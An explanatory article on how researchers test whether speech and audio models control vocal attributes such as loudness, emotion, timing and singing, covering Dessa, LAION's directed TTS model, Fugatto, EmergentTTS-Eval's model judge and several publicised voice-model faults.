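A model *produces* an attribute if the attribute appears in its output, and *controls* it if the output follows the user's request. dGSLM, Meta's model of telephone calls, produces laughter but has no input for requesting it. Similarly, a model whose notes swell by 12 decibels half the time, regardless of what the user wants, produces crescendos without controlling them.

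To measure control, researchers have to vary the request and keep everything else the same:

gain = (average result when asked for a lot − average result when asked for a little) / difference between the two requests

A gain of 1 means the output follows the request fully, and a gain of 0 means the request has no effect. The request should also leave the rest of the output unchanged. If a request for more volume changes the speaker or garbles the words, the model has only partial control.

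Learning to predict audio trains a model directly to produce changes in loudness, pitch and timing, but it trains the model to make them on request only where the recordings contain a request followed by a matching change. Phone calls include people speaking up when asked, but very few callers ask for a steady rise of 3 decibels a second. Training on conversations could therefore teach a model to speak up on request and still leave it unable to follow continuous directions like a conductor's.

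Developers who want control usually train models for it, for example with tags like those of ElevenLabs. *F-Actor* (2026) instead trains a conversational model to follow instructions about how to behave. It keeps the audio encoder fixed and fine-tunes only the language model, on 2,000 hours of data.

### What Block has shown of Dessa

Block announced Dessa, a model that listens and talks at the same time, on 23 October 2026. The Tribune's *Jack Dorseys Block launches Dessa* reports the company's statement that it used "no text, no pretrained models" and only a single rack of Nvidia processors. Block says it didn't explicitly train Dessa to laugh mid-sentence or to speak up on request.

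The recordings contain vocal dynamics. In one, according to IT之家's *Block 推出全双工 AI 语音模型 Dessa*, the model talks about being tired after work and sounds tired. A model trained to predict speech should learn this, because people who say they are tired often sound tired. CzechCrunch reports that The Verge found the conversations a little awkward and unsettlingly human.

Blaze Media's *Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech* (2026) describes Dessa as getting louder by coming closer to an imaginary microphone. If that is right, the model may have learned what a nearby voice sounds like rather than how a person raises their voice. Both would count as speaking up, and both occur in recorded calls. Dessa apparently also links distance with audibility when it listens, since CzechCrunch describes a clip in which it asks someone too far from the microphone to come closer.

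Outsiders can't check much of this. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Dessa is in a research preview behind a waitlist, with no parameter count, API, price, weights or published evaluation. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* notes that every demonstration so far comes from Block. According to NDTV Profit, Block says that the clips are live recordings and that nobody steered the model. But Block chose which clips to publish, and a few successes don't show how often the model fails.

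Press reports have also changed some of the claims. Block's statement says Dessa learns language from "hundreds of times fewer words" than a large language model. The News International changed this to thousands of times fewer, and The Indian Express changed it to "hundreds of words", an implausibly small number.

Several outlets have raised the possibility of hidden tags. According to CzechCrunch, TechCrunch finds it unclear whether Dessa relies on tags as ElevenLabs' models do. Inc. Russia notes that Block describes emotion as built into the model but doesn't specify whether any tags control it. No one has presented evidence that such tags exist. Blaze Media describes a woman's voice in one Dessa video and a man's in another, so something determines which voice is used. Block says the model itself determines this, but a short audio sample or a software setting could have the same result.

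A model trained without text may still have learned from labels. A program can measure the loudness of each clip and attach a code for "loud" or "quiet". Developers could also reward a trained model for complying with requests, which would teach it to speak louder when asked, even if its original training audio had no labels.

### How to test "speak up"

The first part of a good test needs only access to the model. Researchers would record one side of 100 conversations and play each recording to Dessa several times, changing only the last sentence. The speaker would end with "Sorry, could you speak up?", "Sorry, could you say that again?" or "Sorry, could you speak more quietly?" The request to repeat is an important comparison because people often repeat themselves more loudly even when they aren't asked to speak up. The researchers would measure each reply's level before any automatic volume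 adjustment, along with its pitch and its balance of high and low frequencies.

A hundred conversations should be enough to detect a moderate effect. If Dessa's level normally varies from one reply to the next with a standard deviation of 3 decibels, the difference between two replies has a standard deviation of about 4.2 decibels. The average over 100 pairs then has a standard error of 0.42 decibels, so a true rise of 3 decibels would be easy to detect. Pitch and frequency balance would help to distinguish a raised voice from one that has moved closer to the microphone.

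The researchers should then vary the request. "A bit louder" and "much louder" ought to change the volume by different amounts. The researchers should also try mentioning that a lorry is passing, which isn't a request but would probably make a person talk louder. If Dessa reacts only to the standard phrase, that would suggest a narrow learned response or a tag. Graded reactions would make a simple on/off tag unlikely, though a tag with ten levels could still produce them.

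To settle whether tags exist, someone has to inspect everything that enters the network while it runs, including any codes that the surrounding software adds. Recordings of the output aren't enough. Dessa supposedly runs on a MacBook, so anyone with the weights and the program could inspect its inputs fairly easily.

An auditor could test the claim that nobody taught the behaviour only if Block opened its data and training steps. The auditor would look for loudness codes and for rewards tied to volume. The best experiment would be to retrain the model without any exchanges in which one person asks another to speak up. A second model would be trained without the same number of randomly chosen exchanges, to control for the smaller training set. If only the first model stops responding, Dessa learned the behaviour from direct examples. If both still respond, Dessa has probably combined more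 general knowledge about requests and loud voices. Retraining is expensive, but if one rack of processors really was enough to train Dessa, the experiment is more realistic here than for most large models.

### LAION's trained control of timing

LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets and models, deliberately trained a text-to-speech model to be controllable. *Directing a speech model* (Schuhmann, 2026) describes the model, which has 4.55 billion parameters and follows written stage directions in English and German. The team built it by fine-tuning an existing open model, MOSS, several times.

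Earlier versions controlled duration poorly. A sigh that should have lasted half a second could last five. The team traced this to the training prompts, which gave no durations, and added timings to them. Software aligned the transcripts with the audio to find when each word began and ended, and detectors located sighs, laughs and similar sounds. The new prompts could specify, for example, a 3.4-second sentence, a 0.6-second pause and a 0.3-second sigh.

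A 29-minute training run on 32 computing nodes reduced the typical error in clip length to about a tenth of a second. In the next round, the median error over 320 clips was 0.08 seconds, the length of one audio frame, and every clip came within half a second of its target.

These figures refer to the length of the whole clip, which a model could get right while still putting a pause in the wrong place. The prompt template also has a separate field for the number of audio frames. In an example that Schuhmann prints, the timings add up to 8.0 seconds and this field is set to 101, which is 8.08 seconds at 12.5 frames a second. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from a direct instruction about total length rather than from the timings of the individual parts. The result is strong evidence for control over clip length, but weaker evidence for control over the rhythm within it.

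Control over vocal bursts, such as laughs, gasps and sobs, was much weaker at first. In an earlier study with the same line of models, a requested burst turned up in 23.6% of clips with the prompt alone. An adapter (a small set of additional weights) trained on bursts raised the rate to 71.9%, while one trained on emotion lowered it to 16.7%. The detector used for such figures failed to recognise 26 of 77 types of burst even in real human recordings.

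A user can partly make up for weak control by generating several versions and keeping the best. If each attempt independently had a 23.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 1 − 0.764⁸ = 88%. But the attempts aren't fully independent. Even with adapters, five types of burst, including hisses and lip-smacks, never appeared inside a sentence.

### Why emotional intensity stayed low

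The team also wanted to let users choose how strong an emotion should be. Prompts used words such as "barely", "clearly", "strongly" and "overwhelmingly", each linked to a range on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate network rated the emotion in each clip, and software converted the rating into a rank among 3.1 million clips.

When the team asked for the 90th to 98th percentile, the model's output was near the 34th, and only 14 of the 320 clips landed in the requested range. These percentiles are adjusted. At first, a clip with no measurable awe ranked at the 82nd percentile for awe because most clips contain none, so the team rescaled the ranks to make a rating of zero always count as zero. This lowered the average for the same audio from 0.51 to 0.35.

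Trained models produced all the scores for emotion and naturalness. No human listening study supports any of these figures, so a person might judge the clips differently. Duration is more reliable because measuring it doesn't require judging how a voice sounds.

In one training round, the team accidentally left the stage directions out of the prompts, which allows a rough comparison with a model that receives no request. The model from that round reached an average emotion rank of 0.49 on the original scale. The next model, which received directions in both training and testing, reached 0.51. The two tests used different prompts, but the similar ranks suggest that "strongly" barely affected the strength of the emotion.

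Compression is probably not the cause. When the team passed recordings through the codec and rated them again, the emotion ratings before and after correlated at 0.993. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it well either. One method trained the model on pairs of recordings in which one recording fitted the prompt better than the other. Increasing the number of pairs from 236,166 to 1.85 million slightly worsened the emotion rank, from 0.352 to 0.340.

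Another set of pairs addressed the problem more directly. Each contained an intense and a mild recording of the same voice, and which one was right depended on whether the prompt asked for a high or a low level. The model's accuracy at choosing the right recording rose from 56%, not far above chance, to 97.5%. Yet the emotion rank of the speech it generated was 0.337, compared with 0.349 before this training. Schuhmann attributes this to the difference between recognising the right performance and producing it. The training objective only required the right recording to become more likely relative to the wrong one. Training made the wrong recording far less likely, but it also made the right one slightly less likely.

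Reinforcement learning had a different problem. The model generated 16 versions of each line, and training favoured those with above-average scores. For the most extreme requests, almost all the versions fell so far short that they got the same minimum emotion score. Without differences in score, the model had nothing to learn from. With partial credit for getting closer, scores rose during training, but the final model did worse on the stricter test.

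This run nevertheless showed that the model could produce clear speech with stronger emotion than usual, though its instructions didn't reliably elicit it. The team saved the most emotional version that was still intelligible from each group. These 204 clips had a median emotion rank of 0.64, with only about 5% of words wrong. That median isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.35, because the clips included requests for all levels of intensity.

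LAION also trained an adapter for each of 40 emotions and tested 17 of them for side effects. When the prompt named the adapter's emotion, that emotion's rank rose by 0.047 on average. When the prompt named no emotion, it still rose by 0.033, about 70% as much, which is why Schuhmann calls the adapters "tinting, not control". Word errors also increased from 12% to 19%.

Turning an adapter up beyond its trained strength did help in another test, which covered 31 emotions at the extreme level. At one and a half times the trained strength, the emotion rank was 0.064 higher than without the adapter, and the word error rate was the lowest in the test. At twice the trained strength, the gain was 0.084, but a few clips turned into endless laughter. An adapter can therefore work as a crude intensity control, although most of the gap to the requested range remains.

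The most plausible remaining explanation is that the model learned the intensity words poorly because its training data was unbalanced. Around 60% of the clips in the last two rounds of fine-tuning were in the "extreme" range and only 7% in the "faint" one. If "overwhelmingly" appears with nearly every clip, training does little to teach a model what the word changes. The full collection contains hundreds of thousands of milder clips, so the team could test this with a balanced selection, but it had not yet done so.

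### An attempt to steer from inside

The team also tried to bypass the prompt and change the network's internal activations while it generated speech. To find a direction for an emotion, it averaged the activations for clips with a lot of that emotion and subtracted the average for clips with little. It then added this direction to the current activation h:

h ← h + α × (v / ‖v‖) × ‖h‖

Here v is the direction of the push and α is its strength. With α = 0.5, the added vector has half the magnitude of the activation.

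| Push | Word errors per requested word | Error in clip length | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.01 s | 0.458 |
| Emotion, α = 0.5 | 1.139 | 0.27 s | 0.422 |
| Emotion, α = 1.0 | 1.082 | 1.27 s | 0.362 |
| Emotion, α = 2.0 | 0.989 | 7.66 s | 0.391 |
| Random direction, α = 1.0 | 2.065 | 0.04 s | 0.398 |

The speech broke down at every strength. A word error rate above 1 means that a speech recogniser found more errors than there were words in the script. A random direction damaged the words about twice as much, so the emotion directions weren't pure noise, but they didn't increase the emotion.

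In one row of the full results, pushing the model towards higher quality with α = 2.0 produced sound that was no longer intelligible speech, with a raw naturalness rating of only 1.31 out of 6. This could easily have been mistaken for a success, because the emotion rank rose to 0.548 and the naturalness ranks were perfect. The conversion to ranks had failed on audio unlike anything in the collection.

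Despite this failure, the network does contain some information about emotion. Small classifiers could read all 40 emotion ratings from a single layer, explaining 43% of their variation. For 57 qualities of the voice, such as pitch range, tension and breathing, the figure was 82%. Evidently, pushing the activations doesn't always control an attribute that can be read from them. The pushes were also very large, with even the weakest in the table adding half the activation's own length. A much gentler push might do less damage, and might conceivably work.

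Near the point where the network selects its audio tokens, the direction for more emotion was almost opposite to the direction for higher quality, with a cosine of −0.954 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The most intense recordings in the training set also tended to sound the least genuine. Rewarding a model for both emotion and naturalness may therefore push it in opposing directions.

### Changes from one sentence to the next

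Almost all of LAION's tests score one utterance at a time, but a director is more likely to ask an actor to start politely and become angrier with every sentence. To prepare for such requests, the team searched its collection for sequences from one speaker in which an attribute steadily rises or falls. It found 10.7 million of these trajectories and published a list of 7.6 million, without the audio. In about 1.25 million of the full set, one emotion grows while another fades.

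Each trajectory contains two to five clips. In the full set, only 59% of trajectories consist of clips that directly followed one another in the original recording, so many of the others may join moments from different parts of a conversation. The clips average more than ten seconds, based on the published totals, so the collection is suitable for a mood that builds over half a minute but too coarse for a voice that grows louder on a single word. When LAION published the list in August 2026, nobody had trained or tested a model on it.

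### Singing without music in the training data

Singing could be a clearer example of an unplanned ability, because it requires pitch control that ordinary speech doesn't. According to Microsoft's documentation for VibeVoice, an open text-to-speech model, the training data contained no music. The documentation describes the model's singing as an emergent capability and says this is why it may be off-key.

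A speech dataset with "no music data" may still contain many moments of singing, because people hum in podcasts, sing "Happy Birthday" to their guests and imitate advertising jingles. To show that it contains no singing, the developers would have to run a singing detector over the training audio, listen to a sample of what it found and check how much it had missed.

They would also have to show that the model sings a tune and doesn't merely stretch its vowels. The first six notes of "Happy Birthday" move by 0, +2, −2, +5 and −1 semitones. If the model starts at 200 hertz, the notes should be near 200, 200, 224, 200, 267 and 252 hertz. It may start in any key, so the changes between notes matter more than the exact frequencies. A voice that wandered randomly over an octave would come within half a semitone of any given note about one time in twelve, so a model that got most of the notes right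 over many songs would clearly not be wandering randomly.

Changes in loudness are harder to measure in generated songs than in speech. The voice is usually mixed with instruments, so an analyst first has to separate it, which can distort the loudness curve. Producers also tend to compress recorded vocals, which reduces the difference between soft and loud passages. At a common ratio of 4 to 1, a 12-decibel crescendo above the compressor's threshold becomes a rise of only 3 decibels. A song generator trained on finished recordings would learn this flattened version. Its singer might seem to build to a shout, mainly through changes in tone, while the level hardly rose.

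## How unplanned abilities are found by testing outputs

Developers often discover an unplanned ability while listening to samples for some other purpose. Block's account of Dessa speaking up and Microsoft's description of VibeVoice's singing both come from developers. Developers know their training data best, so they can best judge whether they taught a behaviour. But they also choose which samples the public hears, so a published clip proves only that the model produced the sound at least once.

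Users make far more attempts than test teams do. Suppose a voice assistant starts singing in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that tests 300 conversations has a 3% chance of hearing it, while a million public conversations would include about 100 cases. However, users can rarely find out why it happened. In April 2025, a ChatGPT user posted a recording in which the assistant's cheerful "Sol" voice turned demonic while explaining download speeds. TechRadar's *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation* gives the exact version of the app, but the outlet couldn't reproduce the fault. This is weak evidence against the recording, because twenty or thirty attempts would almost certainly miss a rare fault.

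A planned test gives several models the same requests and counts the successes, so researchers can compare their success rates fairly. But it finds only the abilities its designers thought to test. A test of whispers and laughter, for example, would never reveal that a model can sing. A high score also doesn't show where an ability came from.

### How to test a claimed ability

Suppose developers notice that their text-to-speech model whispers a quoted line when the narration contains "he whispered", although no clip has a "whisper" label. They could test the claim that the model whispers the quoted words, and only those, when the narration implies whispering, whereas "the model understands emotion" would be too vague to test.

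A claim about an unplanned ability should specify whether the user asks for the manner of speaking or the model has to infer it. The human listening test in *Voxtral TTS* (2026) covers both cases. Excluding ties, listeners preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs v3 in 55.4% of comparisons when the emotion had to be inferred from the text, and in 51.0% when the user specified it. Only the first result is evidence about whether a model picks up emotion from the words.

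Next, the developers should search the transcripts, captions and tags for whispering, and then the audio itself, because a caption may not mention it. Listening to a sample isn't enough, because it can miss rare whispers. If 3,000 randomly chosen clips contain none, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 clip in 1,000 contains a whisper, but in a collection of 20 million clips, that could still be nearly 20,000 clips. As with singing in VibeVoice's training data, the search needs a detector with a known miss rate.

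If researchers suspect that the model learned from phrases such as "he whispered", they can run the retraining experiment suggested for Dessa, this time leaving out the clips that contain such phrases. They can avoid retraining by comparing two existing models with different training data, but such models usually also differ in size and design.

The test sentences should be new, since developers of later models may have trained on any published list. Some should imply how a line is spoken without using a verb such as "whispered". If the model whispers "The guard is asleep" after "she said, careful not to wake him", it has responded to more than that verb. The same quotation after "she announced to the crowd" serves as a control.

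Scorers shouldn't know which version they are hearing, so the developers have to cut out the narration that identifies it. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for this in *Beyond Naturalness*. They planted errors in synthetic speech, such as stress on the wrong syllable or a cheerful voice for the death of a dog. Three linguists then rated each clip on all the applicable qualities out of ten, including those that nobody had tampered with. The final set of 860 clips has equal numbers of good and faulty examples for each quality. The linguists' agreement was 0.82 for word stress but only 0.47 for intonation, where 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement this low among trained listeners, a test of intonation needs more of them, or a measurement of the pitch contour alongside their ratings.

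Finally, the developers should report every result, including the failures. If the model whispers 62 of 100 lines that call for it and 4 of 100 controls, the first rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points and the difference between the two rates is clear. If some of the 38 failures are spoken quietly but not whispered, that suggests the model responded to the narration but couldn't produce the sound. If the model whispers the narration as well, that suggests it didn't separate the narrator from the character.

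### Fugatto's barking saxophone

NVIDIA's Fugatto is probably the best-known example of an audio model claimed to produce sounds missing from its training data. *Fugatto 1* (Valle, Badlani and colleagues, 2025) describes a flow-matching model with up to 2.5 billion parameters that generates and alters speech, music and other sounds. Its examples of new sounds include a saxophone that barks or meows, a cello that shouts with anger and a person who speaks while barking.

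Fugatto had labelled examples of many attributes, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn them without labels. Its developers argue that audio, unlike text, doesn't contain the instructions that would produce it, so they generated instructions on a large scale. They used audio models to write captions and other models to predict speakers' emotions, which software turned into descriptions. They also altered recordings with audio tools and paired the results with requests such as "increase the F0 variance slightly", where F0 is the pitch of the voice. The developers claim that Fugatto can combine attributes in ways that no training example showed.

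A user can ask for a combination in words, such as "synthesize thunder and rain", or use a method called ComposableART. ComposableART combines separate instructions while the model is generating. At each step, it computes the flow-matching direction, from noise towards a plausible recording, for each instruction and for no instruction at all, and then adds them up:

ṽ = Σ wₖ × [v(cₖ) + γ × (v(cₖ) − v(∅))]

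Here cₖ is an instruction, v(cₖ) is the direction it produces, v(∅) is the direction without any instruction, and wₖ is a weight the user chooses. γ exaggerates whatever the instruction changes.

Suppose that at one point in the sound, the direction is 1 without an instruction, 2 for "saxophone" and −1 for "dog barking", and γ is 2. The saxophone's term is 2 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 4, and the dog's is −1 + 2 × (−1 − 1) = −5. Equal weights of 0.5 give a sum of −0.5. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 2.2, which is much closer to the saxophone's term. The weights can change over time, so that one sound fades into another, and a negative weight pushes the model away from an instruction. The sum can also include directions from two models, such as one trained on speech and one on other sounds.

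A combination made this way is less surprising than one made from a sentence, because engineers designed the arithmetic that combines the parts. It can still fail, since averaging two plausible directions may produce muddled audio.

Valle and colleagues tested all 45 pairs of ten sound events and scored the results with CLAP, a network that rates how well a sound matches a text, where 0 means unrelated and 1 a perfect match. A sound's score rose with its weight. When they asked in words for one event and "NOT" another, the unwanted event scored 0.17 and the wanted one only 0.02, roughly the opposite of what they requested. When they used a negative weight instead, the unwanted event fell to −0.04 but the wanted one reached only 0.06, so the method removed the unwanted sound much better than it produced the wanted one. For comparison, Fugatto's singing scored 0.45 to 0.49 against its captions,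 although scores for such different texts are only roughly comparable.

These scores don't cover the barking saxophone. The evidence for it is a set of samples on a website and what the developers call an informal comparison of models with 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5 billion parameters. Like Wei and colleagues, they define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack. But they found only that the smallest model's abilities weren't "comparable" to those of the larger ones, which is a weaker claim than absence. The main paper gives no success rate for the new sounds and describes no blind listening test of them.

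*Fugatto 1* also does not report a search of the training audio for such sounds. Jazz musicians have imitated animals on wind instruments for more than a century, and saxophonists sometimes growl into the mouthpiece, so a large music collection could easily contain something close to a bark. The size of the collection is also uncertain. The published paper gives at least 20 million entries and, assuming ten seconds for each, at least 50,000 hours. An earlier version, submitted for peer review, gave 2.9 million hours under the same assumption, but the arithmetic supports the smaller figure.

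Melodies provide better evidence because Fugatto's errors can be measured. According to Valle and colleagues, Fugatto never encountered single-line melodies in training, where the music had eight instrumental parts on average. They gave it 250 short melodies as digital notes and compared the pitch of its output with the originals. Fugatto followed the melodies imperfectly, with an average error of 1.00, or 1.74 with a lower γ. The pitch tracker alone had an average error of 0.21.

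A similar test for new sounds would be easy to run. Researchers could request ten animals on each of ten instruments and ask listeners to pick both from lists, so a random guess would get both right once in 100 times. They should also include recordings of a real dog laid over a real saxophone. Listeners would name both sounds in such a mixture, so they should also judge whether they heard one source or two. Running the same requests through all three model sizes would show whether the ability depends on size.

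### EmergentTTS-Eval and its model judge

*EmergentTTS-Eval*, from Boson AI, tests text-to-speech systems on a much larger set of 1,645 texts in six categories. Its developers started with the human-written sentences in the BASE TTS test set and had language models write more. Further rounds of rewriting made each text harder. The emotional texts, for example, contain long quotations in which a feeling intensifies and then gives way to its opposite. Other texts contain stuttering, sneezes, web addresses, equations or phrases from 15 languages.

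One system's readings last about seven hours, so the developers replaced human listeners with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio. It receives the text, scoring instructions and two readings in random order, one of them from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. It then explains its reasoning, gives each reading a score from 0 to 3 and picks a winner or declares a tie. The result is a win rate:

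W = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / number of comparisons

A system as good as OpenAI's would get 50%. The table also gives a quality score, which another network predicts on the 1-to-5 scale that listeners traditionally use.

| System | Overall win rate | Emotions | Vocal sounds, emphasis and pacing | Complex pronunciation | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio, "Ballad" voice* | 65.2% | 88.8% | 82.1% | 40.4% | 3.83 |
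| GPT-4o Audio, "Alloy" voice* | 58.0% | 61.6% | 68.2% | 49.6% | 4.06 |
| Hume AI* | 42.7% | 61.6% | 36.9% | 34.3% | 4.18 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 33.9% | 30.4% | 45.5% | 14.5% | 3.55 |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | 32.4% | 29.3% | 21.1% | 33.8% | 4.33 |
| Orpheus | 30.1% | 31.8% | 39.8% | 10.6% | 3.76 |
| Bark | 8.9% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 8.4% | 3.61 |

*These systems also received instructions for each category, such as to be emotionally expressive.

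Deepgram's system had the highest predicted quality but lost two thirds of its comparisons, so clean sound and expressive reading are different. The two GPT-4o rows use the same model and instructions, but the "Ballad" voice had a win rate 27 percentage points higher in the emotional category. A low score may therefore reflect a dull voice rather than a model that can't express emotion.

The benchmark measures how well systems read difficult texts aloud. It doesn't examine their training data, and nobody outside OpenAI could do so for that company's models. A win rate of 88.8% for emotion is therefore no evidence that the ability was unplanned.

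To check the judge, the developers asked eight people to compare 512 pairs of readings. They then ranked eight systems by their win rates, once according to the listeners and once according to Gemini. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 90.5%, which sounds impressive. For eight systems without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 84

so 90.5% means that the squared differences add up to 8. Swapping first with second place, third with fourth, and so on down the list would give exactly this result.

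The same check gave Qwen 2.5 Omni, an open model, a correlation of 88.1%, for a sum of 10. Yet the developers describe Qwen as close to random as a judge, because it gave almost every system a win rate near 50%. A poor judge can produce a good ranking if it makes enough comparisons. Suppose a judge guesses in 90% of cases and agrees with listeners in the rest. A system with a true win rate of 30% would then get 48%, and one with 60% would get 51%. With 1,645 comparisons each, the random error is only about 1.2 points, so the better system usually comes out ahead. The correlation shows that Gemini can rank systems that differ a lot, but it is weak evidence that Gemini is right about a particular whisper.

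Other evidence from the same work is mixed. Apart from Qwen, the model judges agreed almost perfectly on the ranking, but they may share the same blind spots. Gemini rated Hume AI and Sesame, another open model, higher than the human listeners did, and judges sometimes reported mispronunciations that weren't there.

Developers of later systems have used the benchmark in ways that make their scores hard to compare. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an overall win rate of 81.88%, but Gemini 3 Pro rewrote all the texts first, so the score depends on both how well Fish Audio follows instructions and how well Gemini writes them. Another Gemini model judged the results. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) reports 49.2%, the highest in its comparison of open systems. An extra stage of training raised that model's win rate on complex syntax by 7.3 points and lowered it on emotions from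 72.7% to 63.9%, but barely changed the overall rate.

*TontaubeV1* (2026) describes the correlation of 0.905 as agreement on the ranking of whole systems. In its own tests on audiobook passages, Gemini and human listeners both preferred TontaubeV1 to a competitor, Gemini by a larger margin. The Gemini and human tests used different recordings, and the report warns against treating the result as agreement on individual pairs.

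### How well do model judges hear style?

EmergentTTS-Eval uses Gemini partly because of its results on MMAU, a general test of audio understanding. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt that criterion. In this benchmark, models listen to a clip and describe how the person is speaking. Audio Flamingo 3 had set records on MMAU, but it often misdescribed the voice in the recording. Its descriptions scored 8.21 out of 10 for following instructions but only 3.88 for agreement with what was known about the clips, and 64% of them contained severe fabrications.

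The best general-purpose model, MOSS-Audio, scored 6.32 for agreement, and OpenAI's GPT-Audio scored 5.70. Two sets of reference captions scored 9.48 and 9.86, but the scoring method favoured the references. The judges were text models that never heard the audio. They compared each description with stored notes on attributes such as the speaker's accent, pitch and emotion, and a language model had written one set of reference captions from those same notes. Software had produced the notes for part of the collection, so some may be wrong.

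To check these judges, Chandra and colleagues had thirteen people listen to the clips and choose between pairs of captions. The majority agreed with the judges on 85.9% of the 100 pairs, but on only 73.3% of those with nearly equal scores. Extra training on style captions raised the agreement score of another model, SALMONN, from 4.68 to 7.35, but only from 6.28 to 6.30 on recordings from a different collection. SALMONN may have learned more about how the notes in the first collection describe voices than about how voices sound.

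Invented descriptions also affect the search for unlabelled attributes, because developers increasingly use such models to caption their training data. If a captioner misses most whispers, someone searching the captions may wrongly conclude that the model never encountered whispering. The captioner may also label whispers that aren't in the audio.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro uses tone of voice to choose a reply. They used synthetic voices to record each of 189 sentences with two different emotions, and wrote a suitable reply for each version. Given one recording and both replies, Gemini chose the right reply in 52.1% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if it ignored tone of voice. Telling it to focus on emotion and tone raised this to 60.1%. Five human listeners scored between 62% and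 100% on samples of the same task.

When Gemini received both recordings and had to match them with the replies, it scored 80.6%, or 86.0% with the extra instruction. Evidently it can distinguish between two deliveries but often doesn't use the tone of a single one. This supports the method of EmergentTTS-Eval, in which Gemini always compares two readings of the same text. But Miller and colleagues tested how well it chose a fitting reply, not how well it judged a voice's expression of emotion.

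Bamgbose and colleagues come closer to that question by testing how well two newer Gemini models and two open models detect planted errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected wrong speech sounds fairly well, and its ratings had correlations of up to 0.51 with the linguists' ratings. For unsuitable emotion, the best correlation was 0.46, based on only 46 clips. None of the four models reliably detected wrong intonation, however the researchers worded the request. In some conditions, a model gave every clip the same rating. Most of the errors were deliberately obvious, so subtler ones would probably be harder to detect.

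Results for other attributes are somewhat better. *NVV-SuperBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of laughs, sighs and similar sounds generally follow those of human listeners. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reports close agreement with people on rankings from 416 pairs of spoken replies. For emotion in single clips, *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.464 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and human listeners, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A specialised emotion classifier reached 0.476. Both scores are about as high as the agreement among paid listeners in common collections of emotional speech, so part of the problem is that people hear emotions differently.

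A model judge is useful for comparing widely different systems across hundreds of clips, but researchers need acoustic measurements or blind listening tests to establish that an audio model whispers, speaks louder or changes its intonation.

### When GPT-4o imitated its users

Some unplanned behaviour is a fault. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that during its own safety tests, GPT-4o's voice mode had sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Landymore's *ChatGPT Suddenly Starts Speaking in Terrifying Demon Voice* reports that the model once shouted "No!" before doing so.

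Many developers want models that can imitate a voice after hearing a little of it. Google's AudioLM learned to keep a speaker's voice just by predicting how recordings continue, and several text-to-speech systems offer voice cloning as a feature. GPT-4o's imitation was a fault because it occurred when the assistant should have kept its own voice.

OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to determine the cause, but the training objective suggests one. In a recorded conversation, the user's turn follows the assistant's. A model that predicts what comes next could run past the end of its own turn and generate the user's next turn in the user's voice. The shout of "No!" fits this explanation because it sounds like an interruption, but a single anecdote would fit many others.

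A test should measure the behaviour both with and without a request. If a model imitates users' voices in 95% of cases when asked and in 0.1% when not asked, it has the ability and occasionally uses it at the wrong time. A handful of test calls would probably miss imitation that occurs in 0.1% of cases, but software that compares voices could detect it in thousands of recorded conversations.

### Emma and the hundred As

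On 9 November 2026, the Seattle company Nuance Labs introduced Emma, a video avatar with the face and voice of the actress Courtney Goffney. Emma's underlying model, Nuplex 1.0, produces speech and facial movements together and can listen while it speaks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*.

At the end of that month, a video spread of a user asking Emma to say the letter "A" 100 times without pausing. Hindustan Times reports that Emma joked about the request, agreed and began at a steady pace. After 30 to 40 repetitions, the voice sped up and blurred, then turned into shrieks and what viewers heard as demonic laughter, while the face moved out of sync with the sound. The avatar then recovered and said with a laugh that it had lost count around 40, according to Red Uno's *¡De terror! IA pierde el control al intentar repetir la letra “A”* (2026).

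Nuance Labs has not confirmed a cause. Antonio Tabet, who shared the clip, suggested that repeating a sound too often destabilises voice models. Creative Bloq's *Think you’re talking to an AI bot?* mentions a theory that laughing was the fastest way to get through 100 As. Emma may instead have reproduced a pattern from recordings of people, who tend to speed up, run out of breath and giggle when they repeat a silly sound.

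Tabet's idea has some independent support. EmergentTTS-Eval reports that one slip often leads to more, and it includes five tongue twisters that repeat many times for this reason. We would expect this from a model that predicts each sound from the previous ones. A distorted "A" becomes part of the recording the model has to continue, so another distorted sound becomes more likely. But the paper describes other systems, and none of this explains why Emma's sounds resembled laughter in particular.

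A few experiments could narrow down the cause. Emma could count from 1 to 100, which takes longer than saying "A" 100 times but involves less repetition. If that goes well, length alone isn't the problem. Testers could also have her say "A" at different speeds to see whether the trouble always starts near the 35th repetition or after the same number of seconds. Short pauses after every ten letters might prevent the breakdown by interrupting the pattern.

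If listeners who don't know the source can't distinguish Emma's isolated laughter from real laughter, the model has probably learned to laugh, though why it laughed here is unknown. If they hear only buzzing and broken vowels, the viewers mistook a collapsing signal for laughter. One 80-second video can't settle this, and neither can Emma's own explanation. A model trained on conversation would probably say it had lost count after any failed attempt at counting, because that is what people say.

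## How unlabelled attributes are found inside the network

When a music generator processes a recording, each of its layers turns every slice of sound into a list of numbers called activations. MusicGen-Large, Meta's text-to-music model, has 48 layers that each produce 2,048 activations 50 times per second of audio, or almost 20 million numbers for a four-second clip. If the model has learned an attribute, some pattern in these numbers should vary with it. Searching for that pattern requires the network's weights, which outsiders don't yet have for Dessa.

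### Reading an attribute with a probe

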